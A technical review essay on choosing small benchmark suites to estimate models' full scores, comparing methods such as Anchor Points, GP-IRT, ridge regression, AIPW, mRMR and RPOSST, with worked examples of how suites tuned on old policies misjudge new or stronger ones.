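Smola (2026), in *Submodular Benchmark Selection*, measured how far a fit to known policies can mislead. In this study, whole benchmarks are the test cases. A new model runs a few of them, and a formula predicts its scores on the rest. Accuracy is reported as R², the share of the variation in the other scores that the predictions explain. An R² of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than guessing the average. With 5,452 models and complete scores on the 57 subjects of MMLU, a knowledge test, the R² for five chosen subjects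 was 0.921 when estimated from past results and 0.920 on models that had no part in the choice.

With 83 models on 49 benchmarks, and only about a third of the scores available, the past results implied 0.756, but the new models gave −0.085. Five benchmarks drawn at random did slightly better, at 0.120, but the difference was not significant. Because so many scores were missing, this result doesn't test the effect of small numbers alone. But on another sparse collection, where the selection methods had worked well, Smola cut the models available for choosing benchmarks to about a ninth, and every method he ran did no better than random choice. Too few models had scores on the same benchmarks to show which benchmarks predict which, so a better search method would not have helped.

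*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) finds a similar contrast for agents. Greedy selection, which builds a subset from past results, reached a rank correlation of 0.99 with the full benchmark on Terminal-Bench, the highest for any method on any benchmark in the paper. The correlation was only 0.48 on SciCode and 0.56 on Online Mind2Web, which the paper attributes to overfitting when the population of agents changes. However, SciCode is difficult for every method because so few of its tasks are of middling difficulty.

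*Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter* (Gusev and Zaytsev, 2026) chooses datasets by their properties, such as their size or the shape of the series in them, without using any model's results. On 112 datasets for time series classification, its best strategy reached a rank correlation of 0.95 using only five datasets. On 30 datasets for recommender systems, the gain over random choice was small and usually not significant. Such a method cannot favour a tuning policy by fitting its past results, but it works only where models rank similarly on datasets with similar properties.

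### How cua-speedrun chose its tasks

Aggarwal and colleagues used past results to choose their suites of desktop tasks and checked the method with some care. For OSWorld, three reviewers first removed the tasks that depend on live websites, which cut the pool from 369 to 295. The researchers then gathered nine agents' results on all 295.

Each task has a profile of 18 numbers: the partial-credit score of each agent, and a 1 or 0 for whether that agent completed the task in full. The distance between two tasks is the ordinary straight-line distance between their profiles. The search looks for the suite with the smallest energy distance from the pool, which is

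2 × (average distance between a suite task and a pool task) − (average distance between two suite tasks) − (average distance between two pool tasks),

divided by a constant that sets the scale. The averages include the zero distance of a task from itself. The first term keeps the suite close to the bulk of the pool, and the second rewards suites that are not full of near-duplicates. The third is the same for every suite. The result would be zero if the suite had exactly the same mix of profiles as the pool.

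Trying every suite is impossible, so the algorithm starts from 100 different suites, each spread evenly across the range of profiles. For each suite, it repeatedly makes the swap that lowers the energy distance most, until no swap helps. It then keeps the best of the 100 results.

In the six-case matrix, the two-case suite with the smallest energy distance is {1, 6} (or {2, 6}, since cases 1 and 2 have the same profile). Every policy that passes case 1 fails case 6 and vice versa, so the pair covers the pool well. All three policies score 1/2 on it, which is exactly right for B and C and only 1/6 too low for A, but the resulting tie doesn't help the developer choose between them. The suite {1, 3} is slightly less representative, but A correctly comes first on it.

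Aggarwal and colleagues used leave-one-agent-out validation to test the method on agents that were not used to choose the suite. They removed one agent from the matrix, used the other agents' results to choose a suite, and compared the removed agent's score on that suite with its score on the full pool. They repeated this for each agent.

The same check determined the size of the suite, which is the smallest number of tasks K for which the rank correlation between the suite scores and the full scores was at least 0.95 at K − 1, K and K + 1, for both partial credit and full completion. Requiring three consecutive sizes to pass guards against choosing one that passed by luck. This rule led to a 50-task suite for OSWorld and a 52-task suite for OSWorld2, the second of which leaves out only 11 tasks. The suites for two further benchmarks, CUA-World and MyPCBench, have 26 of 143 tasks and 38 of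 184 tasks, respectively.

The same threshold is stricter when fewer agents are ranked. With nine agents and no ties, each swap of two neighbours in the ranking lowers the correlation by 1/60, so a ranking with three separate swaps still passes. With seven agents, as on OSWorld2, each swap lowers it by 1/28, so a ranking passes with only one swap. This may partly explain why OSWorld2 needed such a large share of its tasks.

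At 50 tasks, the average error on the removed OSWorld agent was 2.16 points, against 4.02 for random suites balanced by difficulty, but it was 4.36 points at 49 tasks and 4.21 at 51. One task more or less should hardly matter, so the low figure at 50 looks like luck. The average over the three sizes is 3.6 points, about 11% below the random suites' error at 50. In a separate comparison with 32 tasks, the advantage in partial-credit scores was also about 11%, at 4.50 points against 5.05. In that comparison, a more elaborate method, which fits a statistical model of ability to the remaining eight agents, did worse than simple random selection.

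There are two further reasons to treat the check as generous. First, some of the agents are closely related. The seven for OSWorld2 include Claude Sonnet 4.6 at two levels of reasoning effort, and the seven for CUA-World include GPT-5.4 twice, through different providers. When one of these agents is removed from the matrix, the results of its close relative are still used to choose the suite. Smola found that predictions usually get worse when the whole family is removed. Second, the check never tests the suite that people will use. Each removed agent is tested on a different suite, and the final one is chosen using the results of all the agents, so none is left to test it.

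Aggarwal and colleagues examined which of the nine agents are on the frontier of speed and performance, meaning that no other agent is at least as good on both and better on one. Based on the full pool, three agents are on the frontier. Testing on the suites identified two of these and added no false ones. A developer relying on the suites would therefore have overlooked one agent worth considering.

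### A search that fitted its own checks

An appendix to the same paper contains the most direct experiment on overfitting. Aggarwal and colleagues gave a coding agent the results of six models on 107 OSWorld2 tasks and had it look for a better way to estimate a model's full score from 32 tasks. The agent could change both the rule for choosing the tasks and the formula for predicting the score from their results. After each attempt it received the validation error, again calculated by leaving out each model in turn, fitting the method to the other five and measuring the error on the one left out. The researchers kept a seventh model out of the whole search and measured the error on it separately.

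Over 34 candidate methods, the validation error fell from 2.43 points to 0.01. The error on the seventh model went from 3.90 to 4.00.

Leave-one-out validation guards against this by predicting each model's result from a fit to the other models, but only if the method itself is chosen in advance. Here the coding agent revised the method after reading the errors, so the results of all six models shaped it even though each model was left out of one fit. A plain average of 32 pass/fail results moves in steps of about 0.03, so an error of 0.01 suggests that the coding agent had also tuned the prediction formula to these six models.

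The experiment covers only one benchmark and one held-out model, and another model might have shown some real improvement. The difference between 3.90 and 4.00 is no evidence that the search did harm. The seventh model also had the larger error at the start, which may only mean that it is harder to predict than the others. Still, the validation error had stopped measuring anything useful about this new model, and its fall from 2.43 to 0.01 would, on its own, have wrongly suggested that the problem was solved.

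This matters for the paper's main method too. Aggarwal and colleagues write that they chose energy distance after multiple iterations of leave-one-out evaluation, and they chose the size of the suite with the same kind of check. They therefore selected the method using the same errors that they report for it. If nine agents have errors of around 4 points each, the average has a standard error of about 1 point. The paper doesn't say how many methods they compared. If they had compared ten equally good methods with independent errors, the one they selected would have looked about 1.5 points more accurate than it really was. The true figure would be smaller because related methods make related errors.

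The comparison with the coding agent shouldn't be taken too far, though. Energy distance is a general formula and the predicted score is a simple average, so neither leaves much room to encode the peculiarities of nine agents. The 50-task suites also reduced the error in estimates of how long the agents take, from 51.0 seconds per task to 31.4, although the search used only scores. This suggests that the suites do represent the pool in some way, even if the improvement at exactly 50 tasks is partly luck.

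For a new agent on the OSWorld suite, it seems safer to assume an error closer to 4 points than to 2. One task out of 50 counts for 2 points, and several of the leading agents in the paper are 2 points apart, at 91.6% and 89.6%. Part of the error may be common to all the agents and cancel when they are compared, but finding out how much would require running some of the new agents on all 295 tasks.

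## Why a suite picked on old policies can misjudge new ones

The suites for desktop agents use an agent's average score on 50 tasks as an estimate of its score on all 295. Several methods for language models also use the results of older models to predict how a new model would do on the cases it never ran. These predictions are usually more accurate than the plain average of a random sample if the new model succeeds and fails in the same pattern as the old ones, but they can be much less accurate if it doesn't.

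### One case from each group

One widely used method, Anchor Points, comes from Vivek and colleagues (2023). They wrote it for classification tasks and grouped questions by how confident the tuning models were in the right answer. Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *tinyBenchmarks*, adapted it to benchmarks that record only how correct each answer is. Their version has four steps:

1. Each case gets a profile, which lists the tuning models' results on it.
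2. A clustering algorithm sorts the cases into groups with similar profiles.
3. The algorithm keeps the case nearest the centre of each group, the anchor.
4. Each anchor gets a weight equal to its group's share of the pool.

A new model then runs only the anchors, and the weighted average of its results estimates its full score. This works if a model that passes an anchor also tends to pass the rest of that anchor's group.

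Suppose a pool has ten cases, each an office task, and three old policies have run them all. Based on the results, the cases fall into three groups: 1–5 (spreadsheets), 6–8 (web pages) and 9–10 (email). The anchors are cases 1, 6 and 9, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

| | Old 1 | Old 2 | Old 3 | New 1 | New 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| Cases 2–5 | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |
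| Cases 6–8 | pass | fail | pass | pass | pass |
| Cases 9–10 | fail | fail | pass | fail | fail |
| Full test | 80% | 50% | 50% | 40% | 70% |
| Estimate from the anchors | 80% | 50% | 50% | 80% | 30% |

The anchors reproduce the scores of all three old policies exactly, but they rank the two new policies in the wrong order. A developer who relies on the anchors deploys New 1, which scores 30 points lower than New 2.

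The spreadsheet cases might belong together because Old 3 could not open a spreadsheet and the other two could. Both new policies can open one, but New 1 cannot read charts, which cases 2–5 require, and New 2 fails on something found only in case 1. The old results could not reveal these weaknesses because no old policy had them. Picking the anchor within each group at random would make the estimates right on average, but any single suite would still give New 1 an estimate of either 80% or 30%.

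### How tinyBenchmarks predicts the rest

Patterns of right and wrong answers can be accidental, so Maia Polo and colleagues also tried grouping the cases by the abilities they require. They used item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing that describes each test taker by one or more hidden abilities, and each question by its difficulty and the abilities it requires. The chance of a right answer rises along an S-shaped curve as the test taker's ability increases.

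In their version, a model with abilities θ passes a case with probability

p = 1 / (1 + exp(β − α·θ)),

where β sets the difficulty and α describes how much the case depends on each ability. With a single ability, α = 1 and β = 2, a model with θ = 1 has a 27% chance of passing, and one with θ = 3 has a 73% chance.

The tuning models' results determine α and β for every case, and the clustering algorithm groups cases with similar values. A new model's results on the anchors give an estimate of θ. The formula then gives a probability for each remaining case, and averaging these probabilities with the observed results gives a predicted full score.

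The full method, GP-IRT, mixes this prediction with the weighted average of the anchors. The anchor average gets the weight

λ = b² / (b² + v),

where b is the estimated bias of the prediction and v is the estimated variance of the anchor average. The mixture therefore relies less on the prediction when the prediction has a large bias. But b comes from fitting the formula to half of the tuning models and checking it on the other half, so it measures the bias for models like the old ones. A new kind of model could have a much larger bias without changing the weight.

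Maia Polo and colleagues tested their methods on 395 models from a public leaderboard, using three quarters of them for tuning. With 100 of the roughly 14,000 questions in MMLU, the estimated scores were off by about 2 points on average, and by no more than 4 points for almost every model. The best methods also did well when the new models were the most recent quarter of the 395. On 40 models specialised in fields such as code, biology or finance, grouping by right and wrong answers became noticeably less accurate, while grouping by item response theory lost only a little accuracy.

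They expect larger errors for a model that fails simple questions but answers complicated ones, and they warn that a rapid rise in capability could cause extrapolation errors. They recommend periodically updating the suite with results from newer models.

### Eleven methods on nineteen benchmarks

The most thorough independent test is *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025), which compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, with results from between 83 and 448 models on each. Eighteen benchmarks test language, and the other, ImageNet, tests photograph classification. The researchers ran each new model on only 50 cases and repeated every experiment 100 times.

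The first experiment used a random three quarters of the models for tuning and treated the rest as new, so the new models were of the same kind as the old ones. Simply averaging 50 random cases gave a score error of 4.8 points. GP-IRT, the previous best method, reduced the error by 30% on average across the benchmarks.

A much simpler method reduced it by 37%. It draws 50 random cases and uses the tuning models' results to fit a weight for each case, so that the weighted sum of a model's results predicts its full score. The weights are fitted with ridge regression, a standard technique that penalises large weights. Trying 10,000 random suites and keeping the one with the best cross-validation result increased the reduction to only 42%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the choice of cases matters much less than learning how to turn the results into a prediction.

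### When the new models are stronger

Developers usually test a new policy because they hope it is better than the old ones. In their second experiment, Zhang and colleagues used the weakest half of the models for tuning and treated the strongest 30% as new. The table gives the average score error, in points, for suites of 50 cases.

| Method | New models similar to the old | New models stronger |
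|---|---|---|
| Plain average of random cases | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Random cases and ridge regression | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Best of 10,000 random suites and ridge regression | 2.7 | 12.8 |
| Anchor Points, weighted average | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| Anchor Points, regression | 3.6 | 13.4 |
| GP-IRT | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| AIPW | 3.3 | 4.0 |

On average, nine of the ten more elaborate methods did worse than the plain average of random cases. The exception was AIPW, which corrects the plain average and beat it on 18 of the 19 benchmarks. The search through 10,000 suites, which had been the best method for similar models, now did worse than the plain average on every benchmark.

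Part of the reason may be shrinkage, because a regression fitted to noisy scores pulls an unusually high score towards the average of the tuning models. Suppose the tuning models average 40% with a spread of 10 points. With 50 cases, the standard error is about 7 points, so the regression treats about 68% of a model's lead over the average as real. A new model that truly passes 80% then gets an estimate of about 67% on average, 13 points too low.

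But this discount should shrink as the suite grows. With 200 cases, the same calculation gives a shortfall of only 4 points. In the experiment, ridge regression with 200 cases still had an error of 11.1 points, compared with 2.0 for the plain average. Noise alone would produce such a slow improvement only if the tuning models were almost equally good, which is unlikely for the lower half of a leaderboard. The relation between the cases and the full score probably changed as well.

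As an extreme example, suppose half the cases in a pool are easy and half are hard. The old policies pass between 20% and 80% of the easy cases and none of the hard ones, so their full scores are exactly half their scores on the easy cases. A regression gives the hard cases no weight, because every old policy had the same result on them. Two new policies pass all the easy cases, but one passes 20% of the hard ones and the other 80%. Their full scores are 60% and 90%, but the regression predicts 50% for both.

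Adding cases does not help, because the regression gives no weight to any hard case. A developer who breaks the tie at random loses 15 points on average. The plain average score on 50 random cases would nearly always rank the better policy first.

This is extremal Goodhart, in which a relation between proxy and goal holds in one range and fails outside it. The rule "full score equals half the easy score" was perfectly accurate for the old policies, and not by chance, so collecting more old policies of the same strength would only have confirmed it. Zhang and colleagues deliberately moved the models outside the old range. Ordinary development does the same, because each round of training aims to produce policies better than those in the result matrix.

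The experiment is a severe test, though, because none of the tuning models came from the top half of the ranking, whereas a developer would normally include the best policies available. When Zhang and colleagues used only ImageNet models below 80% accuracy for tuning, ridge regression still predicted new models within that range well, and its predictions got worse only for better models. This probably explains why Maia Polo and colleagues had good results with recent models. The newest models on a leaderboard are not all stronger than the older ones, so many of them would have been inside the old range. The two studies don't really conflict over GP-IRT either, since its error for stronger models was only 0.1 points above that of the plain average. The S-shaped curve at least allows a very able model to pass cases that every old model failed.

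These figures also measure score error rather than selection loss. Shortfalls harm the choice only when they differ between candidates, as in the example with hard cases, and the average error does not show how much the shortfalls differ.

### Similarity matters too

Two policies with the same score can pass quite different cases, so Zhang and colleagues also measured how closely each new model's results matched those of the tuning models. For a pair of models, the measure is

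(observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

Agreement here means both models pass a case or both fail it. For models with equal pass rates, this equals the correlation ρ that determined how much a shared suite reduces the winner's curse. A new model's similarity is averaged over all the tuning models.

A score near 0% or 100% is easier to estimate than one near 50%. To allow for this, Zhang and colleagues divided each model's error by √(p(1 − p)), where p is its full score. After this adjustment, almost every method had larger errors on models less similar to the tuning models. For ridge regression on random cases, the correlation between similarity and error was below −0.2 on 13 of the 19 benchmarks. This correlation is fairly weak, but the random choice of cases also affects every error and would weaken it. The error of the plain average had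 no clear relation to similarity, as expected, because that method ignores the tuning models.

A suite tuned on earlier versions of a policy may compare minor variants of it very accurately because they are so similar. But if one candidate comes from a different training method, its score may have a much larger error than the other candidates' scores, even though all of them ran the same cases.

### Correcting a random sample

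Augmented inverse propensity weighting (AIPW) relies on old results for only part of its estimate. It requires the suite to be a random sample. For each new model, a separate ridge regression is fitted to the 50 suite cases. It then predicts the new model's result on every case in the pool from the old models' results on that case.

Let S be the new model's average on the suite, n the number of cases in the suite and N the number in the pool. The average prediction is P_suite for the cases in the suite and P_rest for the others. The estimate is

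S + 1/(1 + n/(N − n)) × (P_rest − P_suite).

The fraction in front is (N − n)/N, the share of the pool that the new model has not run. The added term is therefore the average prediction over the whole pool minus the average prediction on the suite. It corrects for a suite that is easier or harder than the pool.

For example, suppose a model passes 60% of a suite of 50 cases drawn from a pool of 1,000. The regression predicts 70% on the suite and 64% on the rest, which suggests that the suite is easier than the rest of the pool. The correction is 0.95 × (64 − 70), or −5.7 points, which lowers the estimate for the whole pool to 54.3%. The regression's prediction for the suite was 10 points too high, but an error that is the same on all cases cancels in the subtraction.

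Even if the predictions are useless, the estimate approaches the true full score as the suite grows, a property that statisticians call consistency. This happens because a lottery picked the cases, so the average prediction for the suite and the average for the rest converge. *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (2026) gives the same explanation for experiments in which a measurement that is easy to collect replaces an outcome that is hard to collect. The estimator remains consistent even when the replacement is misleading, because the researchers know the probability with which they observed each outcome. The guarantee does not cover a suite found by a search algorithm, because those probabilities are not known. A small bias can also remain in short suites, because the regression is fitted to the same cases that it helps to correct.

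Consistency does not make the estimate precise. According to Zhang and colleagues, the correction can lower the variance by a share of up to

r² / (1 + n/N),

where r is the correlation between the predicted and actual results on individual cases. If the pool is large and r is 0.5, the variance falls by at most 25% and the typical error by about 13%. For the stronger models, the measured reduction in error was 12.6% with 50 cases. This is worth about as much as 15 additional random cases. For similar models the reduction was 30%, and 50 corrected cases were about as accurate as 100 uncorrected ones, at 3.3 points each.

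With 200 cases, the gain for stronger models was only 2.3%. Some pools have only a few hundred cases, so a suite of that size covers much of the pool and leaves little to predict. Zhang and colleagues recommend AIPW but add that running more random cases can work just as well. They go too far in concluding that no method beats a random sample of twice the size, even for similar models. In their own averages, ridge regression on 50 cases has an error of 2.9 points, compared with 3.3 for the plain average of 100 cases.

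A correction based on poor predictions can also add noise. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), which introduced a closely related correction, reports an analysis of deforestation with a deliberately weak predictor. The corrected method needed 40 data points to reach a conclusion that the classical method reached with 35. *BayesAME* (2026) reports that a Bayesian extension of AIPW matches or outperforms Zhang and colleagues' version on two question-answering benchmarks.

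### Better selection within the old range

Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026) dispute that the choice of cases matters so little. In *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, they improved both the selection of cases and the prediction. They select cases with an algorithm called mRMR (minimum redundancy, maximum relevance). A case is relevant if a model's result on it gives much information about the model's full score, and redundant if the cases already in the suite give the same information. The algorithm starts with the most relevant case and repeatedly adds the one with the highest ratio of relevance to average redundancy. In the six-case matrix, it would be unlikely to select both case 1 and case 2, because every policy has the same result on both.

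The prediction comes from kernel ridge regression, which weights pairs of cases as well as single ones. Passing two particular cases together can therefore count for more or less than the sum of passing each one alone.

On 13 pass/fail benchmarks, with 30 or 50 tuning models, this combination gave smaller errors and more accurate rankings than the other methods, including the random search that had done best in Zhang and colleagues' study. With 15 tuning models, there were too few results to identify the informative cases, and GP-IRT had the lowest errors. Developers of expensive agents may have even fewer tuning models, which may explain why an ability model did worse than random selection on the nine agents in Aggarwal and colleagues' study.

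Bowyer and colleagues chose their tuning models from ten bands that covered the whole range of full scores, so nearly all the new models fell within that range. Even so, the method tended to rate the weakest models too high and the strongest too low. They warn against using such suites for models significantly better or worse than the tuning models, because those models might pass or fail every case.

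In an appendix, they did test the method on stronger models, and found that AIPW, the approach of Zhang and colleagues, was best there. In another test, they removed whole families of models from the tuning set. mRMR with kernel regression generally remained the best, but its lead shrank. This suggests that a new family with scores inside the old range is less of a problem than a model that scores beyond it.

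mRMR tends to pick cases of medium difficulty, which may explain why it works well for models like the old ones. Such cases separate the tuning models well, but they become easy as models improve. Bowyer and colleagues observed a similar shift without changing the models. They used the results of single attempts to pick suites of programming problems, then predicted the chance that at least one of up to 64 attempts would succeed. More attempts make every problem easier, so a problem of medium difficulty with one attempt may not be with 64. When suites contained 10% or 15% of the problems, the best results came from picking representative cases with Anchor Points and fitting a regression for each number of attempts.

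### Informative for which models?

Item response theory measures how informative a case is with Fisher information. This is high when a small change in ability makes a large difference to the chance of passing, and close to zero when the model is almost certain to pass or fail. It therefore depends on the ability level used to calculate it.

In *Laplace-PSN-IRT*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) calculated how much information each of 29,309 cases from 11 benchmarks gives about a model's ability. At the median model's ability, 44% of the cases gave almost no information, and at the strongest model's ability, 88% did. Averaging over the uncertainty in each case's difficulty reduced these shares to 0% and 6.5%, because a case that may be harder than estimated still gives some information about strong models.

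Neither version of the measure reliably selected better suites than random selection did. The test compared the ranking of 12 models on a suite with their ranking on all the cases. With 200 cases, the suites with the highest Fisher information (the simple version) put about 23% of model pairs in the wrong order, compared with about 11% for the averaged version and only 6% or 7% for random suites. With 400 cases, the averaged version matched random selection, but the simple version still did much worse.

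Mandujano Reyes attributes this to the reference ranking, which came from the same data and statistical model, so any reasonable suite could easily recover it. That explains why random suites did well, but not why the most informative cases did so much worse. Picking cases by how informative they are at a single level of ability may produce a suite whose cases are all about equally difficult. The evidence is limited because only 2 of the 66 pairs of models clearly differed in ability. The same 12 models were also used to fit the measure, which should have made the test easier than one on new models.

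Even which cases are harder can depend on the models tested. In *Are Benchmarks Reliable?*, Hu, Liang and colleagues (2026) ranked six models from weakest to strongest on each benchmark and ran every model 20 times on each case. They flagged a case if weaker models beat stronger ones on it by more than chance would readily explain. On GSM8K, which has school mathematics problems, they flagged 3.8% of the cases with models from the Qwen2.5 family and 28.1% with a mixture of families. On MATH, which has harder problems, they flagged between 4% and 8%, depending on the set of models. On GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions, they flagged around half with every set.

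Some flagged cases have faulty answers or scoring rules, and others may suit particular model families. A developer who tuned a GSM8K suite on Qwen2.5 would see few signs that its cases work differently for other models. Hu and colleagues also used their measurements to select cases. On a measure of how well a suite separates models, their suites improved on the best rival for each benchmark by an average of 17.9%. But they used the Qwen3 family to both select the cases and judge the result, so the figure doesn't measure how well the suites would separate models from another family.

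## Building a suite for the worst case

Most of the methods described so far select a suite to measure the tuning policies accurately on average. Such a suite can still measure one kind of policy badly, and the next candidate may be of that kind. Morrill and colleagues therefore concentrate on the policies that a suite measures worst, using a method called RPOSST (robust population optimization for a small set of test cases).

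### Planning for policies and weights that may change

RPOSST starts from the result matrix. The developer then lists the situations in which the suite may have to work. Each situation pairs a tuning policy, which represents a kind of candidate that may turn up later, with a set of case weights, which represents a full test the developer may later want. For example, if the penalty for leaving the track may change, the list includes a set of weights for each possible penalty. The developer also gives each situation a probability.

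The suite has its own nonnegative weights, which add up to 1. For each situation, RPOSST measures the difference between the suite's score and the full test's score under that situation's weights. It searches for the suite with the smallest errors in the worst situations.

Sony AI's *RPOSST* (2023), a plain-language account of the method, gives an example with five policies, five opponents and results between −1 and +1. For a suite of one case, RPOSST selects an opponent that separates the strong policies from the weak ones, because each policy's result against it is within 0.6 of that policy's average over all five opponents. The hardest opponent may seem a natural choice because it separates the best policy from the other four, but policy 3 gets −1 against it and averages 0.4 overall, an error of 1.4.

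If those five policies were the only candidates, the hardest opponent would be the better suite, because it identifies the best policy. Sony AI argues that some of the strongest policies may later be ruled out for other reasons, and the developer would then need a test that can rank the rest.

### A game against an adversary

Morrill and colleagues treat the search as a game between a designer, who wants small errors, and an adversary, who wants large ones. Each round has four steps:

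1. The designer picks a few cases and their weights.
2. A random draw selects N situations from the list, according to their probabilities.
3. The adversary, who knows the suite, picks the k situations with the largest score errors.
4. The designer loses the average of those k errors.

Under the k-of-N rule, if k equals N, the adversary has nothing to choose and the designer minimises the average error. The designer is then in effect assuming that the candidates will be just like the tuning policies. A small k and a large N make the adversary stronger.

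For example, the suite {1, 6} from the six-case matrix, with its two cases weighted equally, scores A 1/6 too low and the other two policies correctly. If the three policies are equally likely, the average error is 1/18, or about 0.06. Under a 1-of-2 rule, the expected loss is 0.09, because the probability that A appears in at least one of the two draws is 5/9. Under a 1-of-10 rule, the expected loss is 0.16, almost the full 1/6.

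If N grows without limit while k/N stays at, say, 1%, the rule becomes conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average error over the worst 1% of situations. It needs no random draws, because the program can sort the situations by error and count down from the top until their probabilities add up to 1%. With ten tuning policies and four sets of weights, each of the 40 equally likely situations has a probability of 2.5%, so the 1% rule takes the largest error.

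The adversary chooses a driver after seeing the suite because the developer will use one fixed suite for every later policy. Suppose that suite X gives scores that are 20 points off for polite drivers and exact for aggressive ones, while suite Y does the reverse. If the adversary had to choose without knowing the suite, the designer could toss a coin between X and Y and expect an error of only 10 points. But the developer tosses the coin only once, and after that every score for one kind of driver is 20 points off. Letting the adversary see the suite makes the designer count the full 20 points.

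Morrill and colleagues also describe a version in which both sides move at once, for developers who draw a new suite for every test. Two policies may then face different cases, which makes their scores hard to compare.

### The most accurate suites for six cases

Suppose the full test weights its six cases equally and the suite weights its two cases equally. The largest error is then at least 1/6. Three suites reach this minimum: {1, 6}, {2, 6} and {4, 5}. Each leaves all three policies tied at 1/2.

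RPOSST can also adjust the suite's weights. With a weight of 7/12 on the first case and 5/12 on the second, the largest error falls to 1/12 for all three suites. The table leaves out {2, 6}, which gives the same scores as {1, 6}.

| Suite | Weights | A | B | C | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full test | equal | 8/12 | 6/12 | 6/12 | |
| {1, 6} | equal | 6/12 | 6/12 | 6/12 | 2/12 |
| {4, 5} | equal | 6/12 | 6/12 | 6/12 | 2/12 |
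| {1, 6} | 7/12 and 5/12 | 7/12 | 7/12 | 5/12 | 1/12 |
| {4, 5} | 7/12 and 5/12 | 7/12 | 5/12 | 5/12 | 1/12 |
| {1, 3} | equal | 12/12 | 6/12 | 6/12 | 4/12 |

With the unequal weights, the suite {4, 5} puts A alone in first place, but the suite {1, 6} ties A with B. These two suites are equally good by RPOSST's criterion. The suite {1, 3} is much less accurate, yet it gets the whole order right. RPOSST controls the size of the score errors, and a good ranking is only an indirect result.

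For {1, 6} and {4, 5}, the unequal weights reduce the worst-case error but raise the average error from 1/18 to 1/12, because B and C no longer get exact scores. A designer who minimised the average error would keep the equal weights and the three-way tie.

Uncertainty about the full test can determine which of the three suites is best. Suppose the developer may later count cases 4 and 6 three times as heavily as the others. A, B and C would then score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.5 on the full test. Across both versions of the test, the largest error for {4, 5} with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 is 0.10. For {1, 6} and {2, 6}, it is at least 0.18.

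### How RPOSST finds the weights and the cases

For each possible set of cases, RPOSST improves the weights with an algorithm called regret matching⁺. Every case has a tally that starts at zero, and the first round uses equal weights. In each round, the adversary picks the policy whose suite score currently has the largest error. If that score is too low, the algorithm adds the policy's result on each case, minus its suite score, to that case's tally. This raises the tallies of cases where the policy did better than its suite score and lowers them where it did worse. If the suite score is too high, the algorithm subtracts the difference instead. It then resets any negative tally to zero and makes the next weights proportional to the tallies.

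On the suite {4, 5}, the first four rounds go like this:

| Round | Weights of cases 4 and 5 | Most misjudged | Largest error | New tallies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 and 1/2 | A | 0.17 | 1/2 and 0 |
| 2 | 1 and 0 | B and C | 0.50 | 1/2 and 1 |
| 3 | 1/3 and 2/3 | A | 0.33 | 7/6 and 2/3 |
| 4 | 7/11 and 4/11 | B and C | 0.14 | 0.80 and 1.30 |

The weights swing around 7/12 and 5/12. By the tenth round the largest error is 0.086, close to the minimum of 1/12 (about 0.083). A later round can be worse than an earlier one, so the CVaR version of RPOSST keeps the best weights it has found. It does this for every possible set of cases and returns the set with the smallest loss.

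The general k-of-N version has to estimate the losses from random draws. It stops the weight updates after a random number of rounds and makes the final choice with the Successive Rejects algorithm, which repeatedly samples the sets of cases and drops the ones that look worst. Its guarantee holds only with high probability.

Trying every set of cases is practical only for very small suites. A pool of 46 cases contains 1,035 pairs and 15,180 triples, but there are about 10⁵⁷ ways to pick 50 of the 295 desktop tasks in OSWorld. For larger suites, Morrill and colleagues suggest adding a few cases at a time, which may reduce accuracy somewhat.

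They also prove that, if results lie between 0 and 1, the suite of m cases chosen by the CVaR version after T rounds has a loss at most 2√(m/T) above the smallest possible. Their experiments used 500 rounds, which guarantees an excess of at most 0.13 for two cases. Guaranteeing at most 0.01 would take 80,000 rounds. The algorithm can do much better than the guarantee, as it did on {4, 5}. For a fixed set of cases, a developer could also calculate the best weights exactly with linear programming, a standard optimisation technique. The theorem only bounds the loss relative to other suites of the same size, so the error itself may still be large, depending on the pool and the number of cases.

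### From small errors to a good choice

Suppose that no candidate's score error exceeds e. The selection loss equals the understatement of the best policy plus the overstatement of the winner, minus the winner's margin over the best policy. Neither error can exceed e, so

selection loss ≤ 2e − margin ≤ 2e.

The six-case matrix shows that the loss can be this large. With weights of 7/12 and 5/12, e is 1/12. On the suite {1, 6}, A and B tie, and a developer who picks B loses 1/6, which is exactly 2e. On {4, 5}, A leads by 1/6, so the bound falls to zero, and a developer who knew only e and the suite scores could be certain that no other policy is better than A.

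The bound is often too wide to be reassuring. If the suite can misjudge a policy by 10 points, the chosen policy may be up to 20 points worse than the best one. A developer can also use the bound only if e covers the candidate policies, but RPOSST measures e on the tuning policies.

Morrill and colleagues extend the guarantee to candidates whose results are mixtures of the tuning policies' results. Suppose that on every case a new policy's average result is λ₁ times that of tuning policy 1, plus λ₂ times that of tuning policy 2, and so on, where the shares λ are not negative and add up to 1. A policy that picked one tuning policy at random before each race and drove like it would satisfy this. Its suite score S and its full score F are then the same mixtures of the tuning policies' scores, so

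|S − F| = |λ₁(S₁ − F₁) + λ₂(S₂ − F₂) + …| ≤ λ₁|S₁ − F₁| + λ₂|S₂ − F₂| + … ≤ e.

The first inequality holds because the absolute value is convex, so its value at an average is at most the average of its values. The same argument works for any other convex measure of error. Mixing the tuning policies therefore never produces a larger error than the largest error among them.

A new policy may not be a mixture of the old ones. In the six-case matrix, a fourth policy that passes only cases 4 and 5 scores perfectly on {4, 5} but 1/3 on all six cases. The developer would deploy it instead of A and lose 1/3, twice the supposed maximum of 1/6. Sony AI writes that the guarantees give confidence in the test even for unseen policies, but that claim is too strong unless those policies are mixtures of the old ones.

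Making the weights add up to 1 does protect against one kind of change: a policy that passes every case scores exactly 1, even if every tuning policy was much weaker. In the earlier example of extremal Goodhart, where the old policies failed every hard case, a regression could ignore the hard half of the pool. With weights that add up to 1, a suite of only easy cases would give the old policies about twice their full scores, so RPOSST can reduce this error by giving hard cases about half of the weight. But it can't determine which hard cases to include, because every old policy failed all of them.

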